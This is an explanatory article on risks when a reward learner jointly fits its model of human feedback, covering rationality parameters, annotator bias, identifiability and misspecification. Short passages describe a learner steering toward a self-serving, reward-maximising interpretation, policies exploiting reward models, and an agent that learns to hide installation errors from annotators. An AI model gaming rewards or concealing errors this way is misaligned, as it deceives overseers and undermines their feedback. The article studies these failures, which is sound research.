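# Risks of letting a reward learner choose its own model of how humans give feedback

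## What does it mean for a reward learner to choose how it interprets feedback?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called a *reward learner*, infers what people want from feedback such as comparisons, ratings or demonstrations. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. Its best-known use is in training chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Besides the feedback itself, a reward learner needs a *feedback model*, which is an assumption about how a person's wants lead to the recorded clicks and scores. A careful annotator's vote and a bored annotator's vote look the same in the data, so the learner can weight them differently only by using its feedback model.

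Designers usually fix the model of how people give feedback in advance. Some methods instead leave some of its parameters open and estimate them together with the reward, from the same feedback. Each setting of these parameters is an *interpretation* of the feedback. The learner "chooses" an interpretation if training ends at that setting, whether or not any deliberation is involved. The risk is that training ends at a *convenient interpretation*, one that fits the feedback easily, is easy to learn, or makes reward easy to earn, whether or not it is true of the people who gave the feedback.

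### Learning a reward from comparisons

Suppose a company pays annotators to compare pairs of chatbot answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example of such a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and suggested checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer, perhaps because it was right, longer or more courteous, but the vote doesn't record the reason.

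A *reward function* r gives every answer to a prompt a number, higher for better. Nobody observes these numbers, so the learner has to infer them from votes. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If answer A has reward 2 and answer B has reward 1, the difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so annotators should pick A about 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters.

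To learn r, engineers look for the reward function that makes the recorded votes most probable, which means maximising the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. In practice they take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the result on the votes. This is the reward model. In a second stage they train the chatbot's *policy*, its rule for producing answers, to score well:

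maximise (expected reward of the answers) − τ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and τ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts too far can exploit the model's flaws.

### A number for how far to trust a vote

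Plain Bradley–Terry treats every vote from every person as an equally noisy reading of the same rewards. One more parameter relaxes that:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here β is the *rationality parameter*. If two answers differ in reward by 1, an annotator with β = 3 picks the better one 95% of the time, one with β = 0 picks at random, and one with β = −1 picks the better one only 27% of the time. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) notes that practitioners typically treat β as one constant for all annotators and all comparisons. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) takes β to be infinite in its baseline experiments, as if people never erred. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses the same parameter to represent an annotator's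 commitment, from 1 for the ideal worker down to 0 for someone labelling at random.

Suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that A is better than B by one point and that B is better than A by one point. After a vote for A, Bayes' rule gives a probability of σ(β) that A is better. That is 95% if β is 3, 73% if β is 1, 50% if β is 0 and 27% if β is −1. The same vote can therefore be strong evidence for A, weak evidence for A, no evidence, or evidence for B, depending only on how the learner interprets it.

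The interpretation of feedback can vary from vote to vote even when the reward learner doesn't choose it. Horter and colleagues use a separate language model to estimate how likely it is that an annotator's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and they lower β for that comparison as the likelihood rises. They tune the strength of the adjustment on separate validation data. Their formula keeps β between 0 and 1, so the adjustment can reduce a vote's influence but can't reverse the vote.

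### Fitting the reward and the interpretation together

The *joint fit* gives the learner that say. Write φ for all the free parameters of the feedback model. The learner looks for the pair that makes the feedback most probable:

maximise over r and φ: Σ log P(feedback i | r, φ)

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) develops this approach for comparisons of chatbot answers. In its model, β is a function of contextual information about the annotator, such as age or gender, and φ is the set of coefficients in that function. β may be zero or negative, which represents an inexpert or even adversarial annotator. The algorithm alternates between moving the reward a small step towards a better fit with φ fixed and moving φ a small step with the new reward fixed. Each half of the problem is convex, so any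 local minimum is also a global one, but the joint problem need not be convex. The proof that the algorithm converges to the true values assumes that it starts close enough to them.

When an annotator votes for the Zuma answer although the current reward clearly favours the Ramaphosa one, the model assigns that vote a low probability. The learner can raise the probability by shrinking the reward gap between the answers or by lowering β for people like this annotator. Shrinking the gap treats the vote as evidence about what people want, while lowering β treats it as evidence about how reliable such annotators are. A joint fit generally does some of both, and the balance between them amounts to a choice of how to interpret the vote.

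In its simplest version, φ is a single noise level for everybody, but it can hold many more numbers. A common next step, which the 2026 survey describes, is a separate β for each annotator. This is one form of *reliability weight*, a learned number for how far to trust one person's feedback or one comparison. Since the same person may be dependable on some prompts and careless on others, newer models also let the weight change with the kind of prompt.

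None of these captures a preference that leans in a particular direction. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) models such a preference by giving each annotator k a bias θₖ, which it adds to the reward of any answer with a declared attribute, such as being long. If a long answer and a short one are equally good and θₖ is 1, annotator k picks the long one 73% of the time, as if its reward were one point higher. Other leanings are harder to specify. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses annotators who favour whichever answer endorses the stance in the prompt. They may reward opposite sides of a debate depending on which side the user takes, so a bias parameter for either side would not capture this pattern.

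People also judge what they see, which may differ from what happened. An annotator who compares two computer programs without running them is comparing what the programs appear to do. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) models this by assuming that people choose according to the reward they *expect*, given a belief formed from partial observations. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) makes that belief an explicit component, with one part for the concepts the person uses and another for how observations map onto them. If φ includes any of this, the learner can attribute a vote to something the annotator missed rather than to what the annotator prefers.

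### The general form: reward-rational choice

Finally, the feedback model has to specify which options the person was choosing among. These are clear when the person picks between two answers on a screen, but not when they give a single answer a thumbs-down, because the person sees no alternative to it.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put all these cases into one scheme. They treat any piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options C. A *grounding function* ψ maps each option to the behaviour it stands for, since a reward function can score behaviour but cannot score a button press. The person then picks options with a probability that grows exponentially with their reward:

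P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), summing over every option c′ in C

Choice models of this form are called *Boltzmann-rational*, after Boltzmann's formula for the energy states of a gas. If C contains only two answers, A and B, and each stands for itself, dividing the top and bottom by the numerator gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))), which is Bradley–Terry with β again. Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula by assuming that people settle, on average, for a choice within some margin of the best, and otherwise assuming as little as possible. A wider margin means a smaller β.

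Jeon and colleagues wrote about robots. Carried over to a chatbot, four of their feedback types look like this:

| Feedback | Options the person had | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two answers shown | The answer itself |
| Demonstration | Every answer the person could have written | The answer itself |
| Thumbs up or down | Up, down | Up: the answer given. Down: the answer the person had expected |
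| Stopping the chatbot | Stop it, or do nothing | Stop: the output so far. Nothing: the full output |

The third row shows how heavily a learner's conclusions can depend on the grounding. Studies found that people training machines reward and punish relative to their expectations. A thumbs-down on a good answer may therefore come from someone who expected an excellent one, and a learner that takes it as a plain low score will misread it. Jeon and colleagues warn that the designer may get the option set wrong when nobody observes it. In the worst case in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the learner updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

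*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the scheme, applying it to both demonstrations and comparisons. It allows only non-negative values of β, so the learner can't interpret anyone's feedback as the opposite of what they prefer. In this scheme, an interpretation is a particular C, ψ and β, together with any biases and beliefs the designer adds. A joint fit can estimate any of these along with the reward.

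### Three forces that can select an interpretation

If several interpretations of the feedback are available, there must be some way to choose one. The most obvious criterion is likelihood, where training favours the interpretation that makes the recorded feedback most probable. When two interpretations predict different votes, this tends to favour the true one, given enough data and a feedback model of the right general form. But some interpretations predict exactly the same votes. In Ferrara and colleagues' model, for example, lowering every annotator's bias towards long answers by one point and raising the reward of all long answers by one point leaves every probability unchanged.

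The learner's interpretation then depends on details of the model and the optimiser, including the starting values, the learning rates and how the programmer happened to write the parameters. Ferrara and colleagues add bias terms to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the chatbot on the votes without a separate reward model and calculates the reward from the chatbot's own probabilities. If annotators like long answers, training can account for this by adjusting the bias parameters or by making the chatbot more long-winded. Ferrara and colleagues explain that which of these happens depends on the dynamics of training, not on the objective. The bias parameters have their own learning rate and a smooth path to their best values, so they take up most of the preference before the chatbot does.

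Writing the same set of possible biases in a different mathematical form can change how a reward learner interprets feedback. On a dataset with 227 real annotators, Ferrara and colleagues compared giving each person one free number with using a shared average plus a deviation for each person. Both forms can express exactly the same interpretations, but the free numbers averaged only 61% of the shared average for length and 50% for formatting. The choice of form therefore partly determined how much of the annotators' preference for length was treated as bias and how much as a sign of quality. Plain DPO made a small chatbot's answers 96 tokens (words or parts of words) longer on average, and the version with a shared average removed about half of that increase. Nobody knows how much should have been removed, since a longer answer is sometimes better.

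Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, using the same votes and loss. One kind computes the reward from the model's internal summary of an answer, and the other from the probability the model gives to the answer's words. The second kind relied more on surface wording and often ranked answers less accurately when the researchers paraphrased or translated them. A small design decision in the reward model can therefore change what a learner learns from the same votes. The learner did not choose how to interpret feedback in this study, because the feedback model was fixed.

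The third force is the reward the learner earns. Two interpretations might fit the votes equally well. Under the first, annotators wanted correct answers, and the chatbot scores 0.4 on average. Under the second, they wanted a confident tone, and it scores 0.9. A training process in which a higher score can shift φ will drift towards the second, even though the votes don't favour it. This is a *self-serving interpretation* in the strict sense. It requires no intention to deceive, only that the score can affect the parameters that define it or the feedback that determines those parameters. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while optimising it, and shows that such an agent can steer the learning towards a reward that is easier to optimise.

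Ordinary reward-model training has no such path. The reward model is fitted to votes that have already been collected, and it stops changing before the policy starts to earn reward from it. Only the likelihood and the built-in preferences shape the interpretation, so it may happen to bring the policy more reward, but it isn't chosen for that reason. A policy may later exploit errors in the finished reward model, a problem known as reward hacking, but that doesn't change the interpretation. DPO merges the two stages, but it has no such path either when it trains on a fixed set of votes, because its loss measures how well the model predicts those votes and no answer earns reward during training.

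This separation is an engineering convention, however, and some recent systems drop it. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes methods that update the reward model and the policy together, because a frozen reward model becomes unreliable as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. One of these methods feeds the policy's internal states into the reward model. Updating both together does not by itself make an interpretation self-serving, since the reward model may still be updated only on evidence about what people want. Whether the third force is present depends on what drives the reward model's updates and whether the policy can influence what drives them.

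## Why not fix the feedback model in advance?

A designer could remove the free parameters by setting β to 1 for everyone, writing down the options and their groundings, and keeping training from changing any of it. The learner would then have only one way to interpret feedback, so it could not choose an interpretation for convenience. But a fixed feedback model is almost certainly wrong about people, and a wrong model can distort the inferred reward however much feedback the learner has.

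### Good predictions from the wrong values

The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans make this argument about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from people's behaviour. In one of their examples, someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it are enough to bring its score below 99.

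Choosing a model by likelihood can select the wrong one in the same way. Suppose the enjoyment model gives boring work a probability of 99% every day, and the person does it on 99 days out of 100. The model's log-likelihood is 99 × log(0.99) + log(0.01), or about −5.6. A goal model that gives each day's actual behaviour a probability of 94% scores lower, at 100 × log(0.94), or about −6.2, so the learner chooses the enjoyment model. That model then fails when the situation changes. If a shortcut to the goal appears, it wrongly predicts that the person will carry on with the boring work.

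One objection is that real behaviour is richer than this. The way someone studies may reveal that they are working towards an exam, so a model that includes the exam should predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans find this objection reasonable, but they point out that language models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted it better than models built on grammatical trees, even though the trees had more support in linguistic theory.

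Steinhardt explains in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* why more data reduces overfitting but doesn't fix the error from a wrong model. A reward function is a latent variable, meaning that it never appears in the data. If some setting of the model matches the true process, fitting the model to enough data will generally find that setting. If none does, the setting that predicts best depends on which data the researcher collected. Fitting a straight line to part of a curve has the same problem, since each part gives a different slope.

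Adding a free noise parameter does not always fix the problem. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. They ran two learners on her choices, and both jointly estimated how much she valued finishing and how noisy her choices were. The second learner also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a well-documented tendency to give too much weight to the near term. After six days of waiting, the first learner assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she finished it on the last day, that learner fit the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of her reward returned to roughly where it had started. The second learner, which had a parameter for the mistake Alice was actually making, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

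A learner that models a person's mistakes correctly can even infer the reward better than if the person had made none. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which this happened when the learner knew the person's type of irrationality. For example, a flawless annotator always picks the better answer, whether it is better by one point or by three. A noisy annotator with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so the learner can estimate the size of the gap from how often the annotator errs.

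### Measuring β instead of assuming it

Few deployed systems model anything as specific as procrastination, but most have a β, which designers usually leave at a default. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it helps to measure β separately for each type of feedback. The study simulated people moving through a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where each colour earned a different reward. The learner inferred those rewards from five demonstrations, five comparisons or five emergency stops, using either the default β = 1, a fitted β or the true β. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted value worked significantly better than the default and about as well as the true value.

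Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases, which no value of β describes exactly. Fitting β still helped when people were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments. With both biases at once, the default learner lost 37% of the possible improvement over random play, the learner with a fitted β lost 11%, and a learner with a perfect model of the biases lost 5%. Fitting β did not help when people overestimated their chances of a good outcome.

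The paper also includes a study in which seven people each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons. The demonstrations were deliberately hard to give, because the game ran at six steps a second and the player's marker kept sliding if they didn't press a key in time. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The clearest gain came when the learner could choose which type of feedback to ask for next (p = 0.0001). The sample is small, but we would expect this pattern if β matters most where people struggle.

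However, this was not a joint fit. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β in a separate calibration phase, in which they told people what reward to pursue:

choose β to maximise Σ log P(choice i | r′, β), where r′ is known

Because r′ is known, the learner can't explain an odd choice by changing the reward and has to treat it as evidence about noise. Participants in the user study saw each of five reward functions on the screen, and the learner was tested on one reward after β was fitted to the other four. The paper mentions that β could also be fitted when the reward is unknown, by averaging over possible rewards, but doesn't test this. The results are therefore a good argument for measuring β, but they don't show that a learner can safely pick β while it is still working out the reward.

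The study also found that guessing β too high does much more damage than guessing it too low. Suppose A is truly better than B by one point, and an annotator votes for B by mistake. The learner will calculate that the exact reverse of the true reward is e^β times as likely as the true reward to have produced that vote. This factor is 2.7 at β = 1, 20 at β = 3, and about 22,000 at β = 10. A low guess is safer because, if people make no mistakes, the true reward stays among the best-fitting ones for any β from zero upwards.

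Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward a low β when no good estimate is available. This is also the best argument for a fixed model, since a cautious constant needs no calibration and training can't adjust it. But a learner with a low β stays unsure for longer and may ask the wrong questions. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A learner that assumed β = 1 for both did worse, largely because it chose its questions badly.

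### When does a wrong model mislead?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out mathematically which errors in a behavioural model are harmless. They assume unlimited data, so that the learner knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each situation. They then ask whether the inferred reward is sure to rank all possible policies in the same order as the true one, or at least to agree on which are best. For a learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person, the answers are as follows:

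| What the learner gets wrong | Same ranking guaranteed? | Same best policies guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| The size of β, when the true β is positive | Yes | Yes |
| The form of the noise, when the best action is still the most likely one | No | Yes |
| A person who most often takes a worse action | No | No |
| How much the person discounts the future | No | No |
| How actions affect the world | No | No |

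A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no such guarantee against any error.

The first row seems to contradict Ghosal and colleagues, who found that a wrong β can be ruinous. The results differ because the data and the allowed rewards differ. In the Boltzmann formula, β and the reward appear only as a product, so a learner that assumes β is twice its true value can compensate by halving every reward, which leaves the ranking intact. It can do this reliably when it has the person's exact choice frequencies. Ghosal and colleagues gave their learner five pieces of feedback and fixed the overall size of the rewards, so an inflated β made the learner too confident in a handful of choices.

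Rescaling the rewards also can't correct for both errors if a learner overestimates β for one annotator and underestimates it for another. Getting the sign of β wrong is worse, because the learner then infers the reverse of what the person wants.

Skalse and Abate also show that, for the common behavioural models, a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, as measured by comparing how the inferred and true rewards rank policies. A tiny error in the discount rate or in the assumed effects of actions can be enough, as can a tiny change in the person's observed behaviour.

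Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful answer, though they begin with a worst case. They prove that for any set of demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, such as steering, and any model the learner might assume, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the one the learner infers. This person is disproportionately likely to take the very actions in the dataset. In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner sees a pick of 1 and infers that the person prefers high numbers. In fact the person prefers low numbers but greatly overvalues a narrow range around 1. That range can be arbitrarily narrow, so the model can be almost perfect overall and still be wrong about the only pick the learner sees.

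Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and they prove a reassuring bound for better-behaved cases:

expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between true and assumed behaviour

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, averaged over the situations the person meets. Halving it halves the bound. The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the reward's parameters move away from their best values, so the bound is useful only if behaviour is informative about the reward. The proof assumes that a single reward fits best and that the likelihood has one smooth peak, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which this condition fails.

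Hong and colleagues' experiments agreed with the bound. They recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner then tried to infer the pad's position from the imitator's play. Its estimate steadily improved as the researchers changed its model of the player from near-perfect play towards the way people really played.

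Both sets of results can be true because they use different measures of error and allow different rewards. Suppose A is better than B by 0.01 points, but the learner infers that B is better by 0.01. With β = 1, A should win 50.25% of the votes under the true reward and 49.75% under the inferred one, so a tiny error in the behavioural model is enough to make the learner infer the wrong reward. The resulting mistake is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure, because the inferred difference is off by only 0.02, but as large as possible by Skalse and Abate's, because the preference is reversed. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof about small changes in behaviour relies on people who are nearly indifferent to everything, and that such people may be rare.

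The discount rate raises a different issue. A reward function can contain large bonuses followed by equally large penalties that cancel exactly at one discount rate and so don't affect behaviour. At a slightly different rate they no longer cancel, and the difference can outweigh the rest of the reward. Skalse and Abate allow such rewards. Hong and colleagues exclude them by assuming that only one reward fits best. In their experiments, the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the pad.

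Improving the feedback model is therefore usually worth the effort, but a nearly correct model does not by itself protect against learning the wrong reward when the learner can choose from a very wide range of rewards, as a large neural network can. The results on discounting matter less when people vote between two finished answers, since there is no sequence of actions. They could matter for an AI agent that learns by watching people carry out long tasks.

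### Overconfidence in one source among several

A learner that uses several kinds of feedback might be able to make up for a badly wrong assumption about one of them. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MAVRL* with a learner that infers a single reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, using a separate feedback model for each. They generated comparisons with β = 0.01 while the learner assumed 5, and demonstrations with β = 0.1 while it assumed 10. They also gave the ratings noise that the learner didn't expect, and made the simulated supervisors much slower to press stop than the learner assumed.

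The table gives results from one of their grid worlds, averaged over ten runs. A score of 100 means near-optimal behaviour and 0 means random behaviour. Each cell shows the score with an accurate model, then the score with noisy data and a wrong model. The standard errors on the second score reach 15 points.

| Affected feedback | Learner with only that feedback | Learner with all four types |
|---|---|---|
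| Comparisons | 59 → 47 | 100 → 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80 → 15 | 100 → 38 |
| Ratings | 41 → 30 | 100 → 100 |
| Stops | 84 → 29 | 100 → 100 |
| All four | – | 100 → 43 |

Combining sources gave good protection except when the demonstrations were at fault. This exception is surprising because the learner had only one demonstration, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. A likely reason is that at β = 10 it treated every step of that demonstration as close to the best possible move, the overestimate Ghosal and colleagues warn about.

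We can't attribute the drops in score entirely to the wrong assumptions. With β = 0.01, the comparisons were almost random. A learner that knew this would have ignored them, but it would still have had almost nothing to learn from. Baur and colleagues changed the data quality and the accuracy of the feedback model together, so their comparison with clean data doesn't separate the two effects. They also simulated all of the feedback, so their tests leave out the irregular mistakes that real people make.

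### What fixing costs and what calibration needs

If the feedback model is fixed, the learner can't change it to a more convenient interpretation, but it often has to attribute any influence the model omits to the reward. For example, if the model omits annotators' preference for long answers, the learner will treat length as a sign of quality, and more votes from the same annotators will make it more certain. Using a single low β for everyone reduces the weight of these votes but doesn't correct their bias. It also makes poor use of careful annotators' work, because the learner trusts them no more than careless ones.

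Calibration avoids some of these problems if the designer can find tasks where the right reward is known. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, twenty pieces of calibration feedback per type were enough to estimate β with an average error of about 0.05. But people must be able to adopt a reward they are given, which is easy when the reward is a score for stepping on coloured tiles and much harder when it is the quality of an essay. For chatbot feedback, the nearest substitute is an anchor, such as a question whose correct answer the designer knows.

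The measured β must also carry over to the real task. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best-fitting β hardly changed between rewards for short-sighted people, but varied a good deal for over-optimistic ones. Even with a stable β and a model that described behaviour well, inference suffered for extremely short-sighted people because many different rewards explained their behaviour about equally well.

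Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a mistake. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed. He may value smoking, or he may be addicted and not value it. Both explanations predict the same behaviour across a wide range of circumstances, and people choose between them using what they know about addiction. A calibration task doesn't settle such a case, because its designer must first say what the person wants.

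Most feedback on chatbots comes with no known reward attached. A designer who wants β to differ between annotators, or who wants to learn a whole planner that includes people's biases, must therefore estimate these from the same votes used to infer the reward.

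## Can feedback alone separate the reward from its interpretation?

Feedback alone generally can't separate the reward from its interpretation, even if the learner has unlimited feedback. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. A reward fitted jointly with a feedback model usually isn't identifiable, but how much this matters depends on which parameters are free. Votes still determine which answers are better if everyone shares one positive β, but they don't constrain the reward at all if the learner may use any feedback model.

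Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of rewards that fit the feedback equally well the *feasible set*. They note that most methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward. They instead measure the ambiguity by the loss it could cause. For each option open to the learner, they calculate the loss under the least favourable reward in the set, then choose the option for which this loss is smallest. If even the smallest loss is large, the feedback is too uninformative for the task.

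Some ambiguities do no damage because they don't change any decision. For example, a designer could add 100 to every reward, or add bonuses and penalties that cancel at the discount rate in use, and the best choices would stay the same. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, notes that behaviour can't rule out such additions unless the designer restricts the rewards beforehand.

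### Scale

Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B 88% of the time. A learner with β = 2 infers a reward gap of 1, while a learner with β = 0.5 infers a gap of 4, because σ(2 × 1) = σ(0.5 × 4) ≈ 0.88. Since β and the reward appear only as a product, fitting them jointly to the votes can't determine which version is right. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same problem in competitive games, where a careful player with little at stake behaves just like a careless player with a lot at stake.

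The usual remedy is a convention, such as setting β to 1 or fixing the overall size of the rewards. The convention doesn't have to be true. In simulations by Virk and colleagues, a learner that assumed the wrong overall size, by factors from 0.1 to 10, still accurately recovered the relative importance of the reward's features.

Scale does matter when the learner weighs the reward against something else, such as the penalty in RLHF for drifting from the starting model. With τ = 1, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of answering A rather than B by e (about 2.7) if the reward gap is 1, and by e⁴ (about 55) if the gap is 4. Engineers can compensate by adjusting τ.

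Feedback alone can't separate the reward from its interpretation if the learner infers a separate reward function for each person and adds the results. Suppose Ana chooses A over B 88% of the time, and Ben chooses B over A 73% of the time. If both have a rationality parameter of β = 1, the reward gap between the options is about 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben, so A has the higher total reward. If Ana has β = 2 and Ben has β = 0.5, the gap is about 1 for Ana and 2 for Ben, so B has the higher total. Both pairs of β values predict the same votes.

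Feedback is less ambiguous when annotators share one reward function. If one annotator picks A 88% of the time and another picks it 73% of the time, the β of the first must be twice that of the second, and only the overall scale remains undetermined. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, find a similar ambiguity in a model that gives every answer its own noise level. Multiplying all the rewards and noise levels by the same number changes no predicted vote, but they prove that two anchors are enough to remove the ambiguity.

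### Sign

The product β(r(A) − r(B)) also stays the same if both β and the rewards change sign. Annotators who like A and vote for what they like produce the same votes as annotators who like B and vote for what they dislike. The learner would recommend A under the first interpretation and B under the second.

Most systems avoid this by assuming that β is positive. This is a safe assumption about annotators as a group, but it doesn't fully remove the ambiguity if the learner can give some individuals a negative β. Suppose 90 annotators usually pick A and 10 usually pick B. The predicted votes are exactly the same whether the 90 are reliable and the 10 are reversed, or the other way around. A designer can choose between these explanations by assuming that most people are reliable, but a learner that starts by treating the wrong group as reliable may reinforce its own mistake.

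### A separate noise level for each comparison

Some comparisons are harder than others, so a designer might want a joint fit to estimate a different β for each one. The feedback would then leave much more than the reward's scale or sign undetermined.

Suppose annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time and C to D 60% of the time. The learner can work backwards from a vote share p to the reward gap:

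gap = log(p / (1 − p)) / β

With β = 1 for both pairs, the reward gaps are log 9 = 2.20 and log 1.5 = 0.405. Setting β = 0.1 for the second pair alone raises its gap to 0.405 / 0.1 = 4.05, but the predicted votes are still 90% and 60%.

Suppose A and B answer an arithmetic question, and B contains an obvious mistake. C and D answer a medical question, and only C mentions a drug interaction that few annotators know about. An update would make the chatbot give B instead of A and, equally often, C instead of D. With a constant β, the update changes the total reward by −2.20 + 0.41 = −1.79, so the learner rejects it. With β = 0.1 for the medical pair, the change is −2.20 + 4.05 = +1.85, so the learner accepts it. Both cases rank A above B and C above D. Only the relative size of the two reward differences has changed, but training a chatbot involves many trade-offs that depend on it.

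Either interpretation could be right. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls a comparison "hard because close" if the two answers really are about equally good, and "hard because hidden" if one is much better but the annotator would have to work to notice. Both produce votes near 50–50. Xing writes the log-odds of a vote as

log-odds = default + β × gap

where β stands for attention and the default covers habits such as picking whichever answer comes first. Xing then proves two results about a learner that can set these numbers separately for each pair. Without defaults, it can fit the votes with any reward function that never contradicts the majority. With defaults, it can fit them with any reward function whatsoever. If it wants D to be better than C by 3 points, for example, it can set β to 1 and assume a habit of picking C worth 3.41.

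Keeping β constant avoids this freedom, but it can produce the wrong ranking. In an example of Xing's, the true rewards of three answers are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Annotators see the difference between B and C easily but pay less attention to the other pairs. At one noise level that Xing considers, the votes are as follows:

| Comparison | Share voting for the better answer |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60% |
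| A against C | 60% |
| B against C | 88% |

The majority picks the better answer in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. When all pairs appear equally often, the model ranks answers by their average share of the votes. B averages 64% (from 40% and 88%) and A averages 60%, so collecting more votes makes the learner more confident in the wrong order.

In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for A over B and for B over C must add up to the log-odds for A over C. In this example the first two add up to 2.4, while the third is 0.4, so the votes are inconsistent with the model. Xing ran this kind of check on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models, and found inconsistencies too large to be sampling error. A designer who finds such inconsistencies knows that one reward with one β doesn't fit, but not what to change, because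 the cause could be uneven attention or differences in taste between voters.

Economists have the same problem with consumer choices. *Time Will Tell* (2018) starts from the well-known fact that noisy choices reveal nothing about the structure of preferences unless one makes assumptions about the noise. It shows that response times can replace these assumptions if they meet a statistical condition. The idea is that people decide faster when they see a large difference between the options. Response times might therefore help detect comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value, but an annotator who has never heard of the drug interaction may quickly choose the wrong answer.

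### Events the annotator never saw

If annotators can't see everything, the learner could try to model what they believe about the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyzes the best case for this approach, where the learner knows those beliefs exactly. Even then, the annotators' votes may not be enough to determine the reward.

In one of its examples, an AI agent installs graphics software and can add a command that hides error messages. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same with or without the command. Suppose the annotator considers both cases equally likely, and her votes imply that a successful installation is worth 5 points on average. She may value an honest success at 6 and a success with the command at 4. But values of 0 for an honest success and 10 for one with the command have the same average, so they predict the same votes, and an agent trained on them would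 learn to hide errors. More votes of this kind can't show which values are hers, because she never knowingly compares the two cases.

The general result has the same form. Let G(s) be the total reward of a sequence of events s, and let b(s | o) be the probability that an annotator who observes o assigns to s. Her votes depend only on her expected total:

Σ b(s | o) · G(s), summing over all sequences s

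A learner can therefore add any function G′ to G without affecting the votes, as long as the expected value of G′ is zero given anything she might observe. In the example, G′ is −6 for the honest success and +6 for the other. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that unlimited votes determine G except for an added constant and an added G′ of this kind, where G′ must also be a total that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce.

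That restriction can remove the ambiguity altogether. In another example, the agent installs a programming library and chooses between a silent log and a detailed one. One change to the totals would not affect the annotator's votes, but no assignment of rewards to states produces it. Knowing her beliefs is therefore enough to recover G up to a constant.

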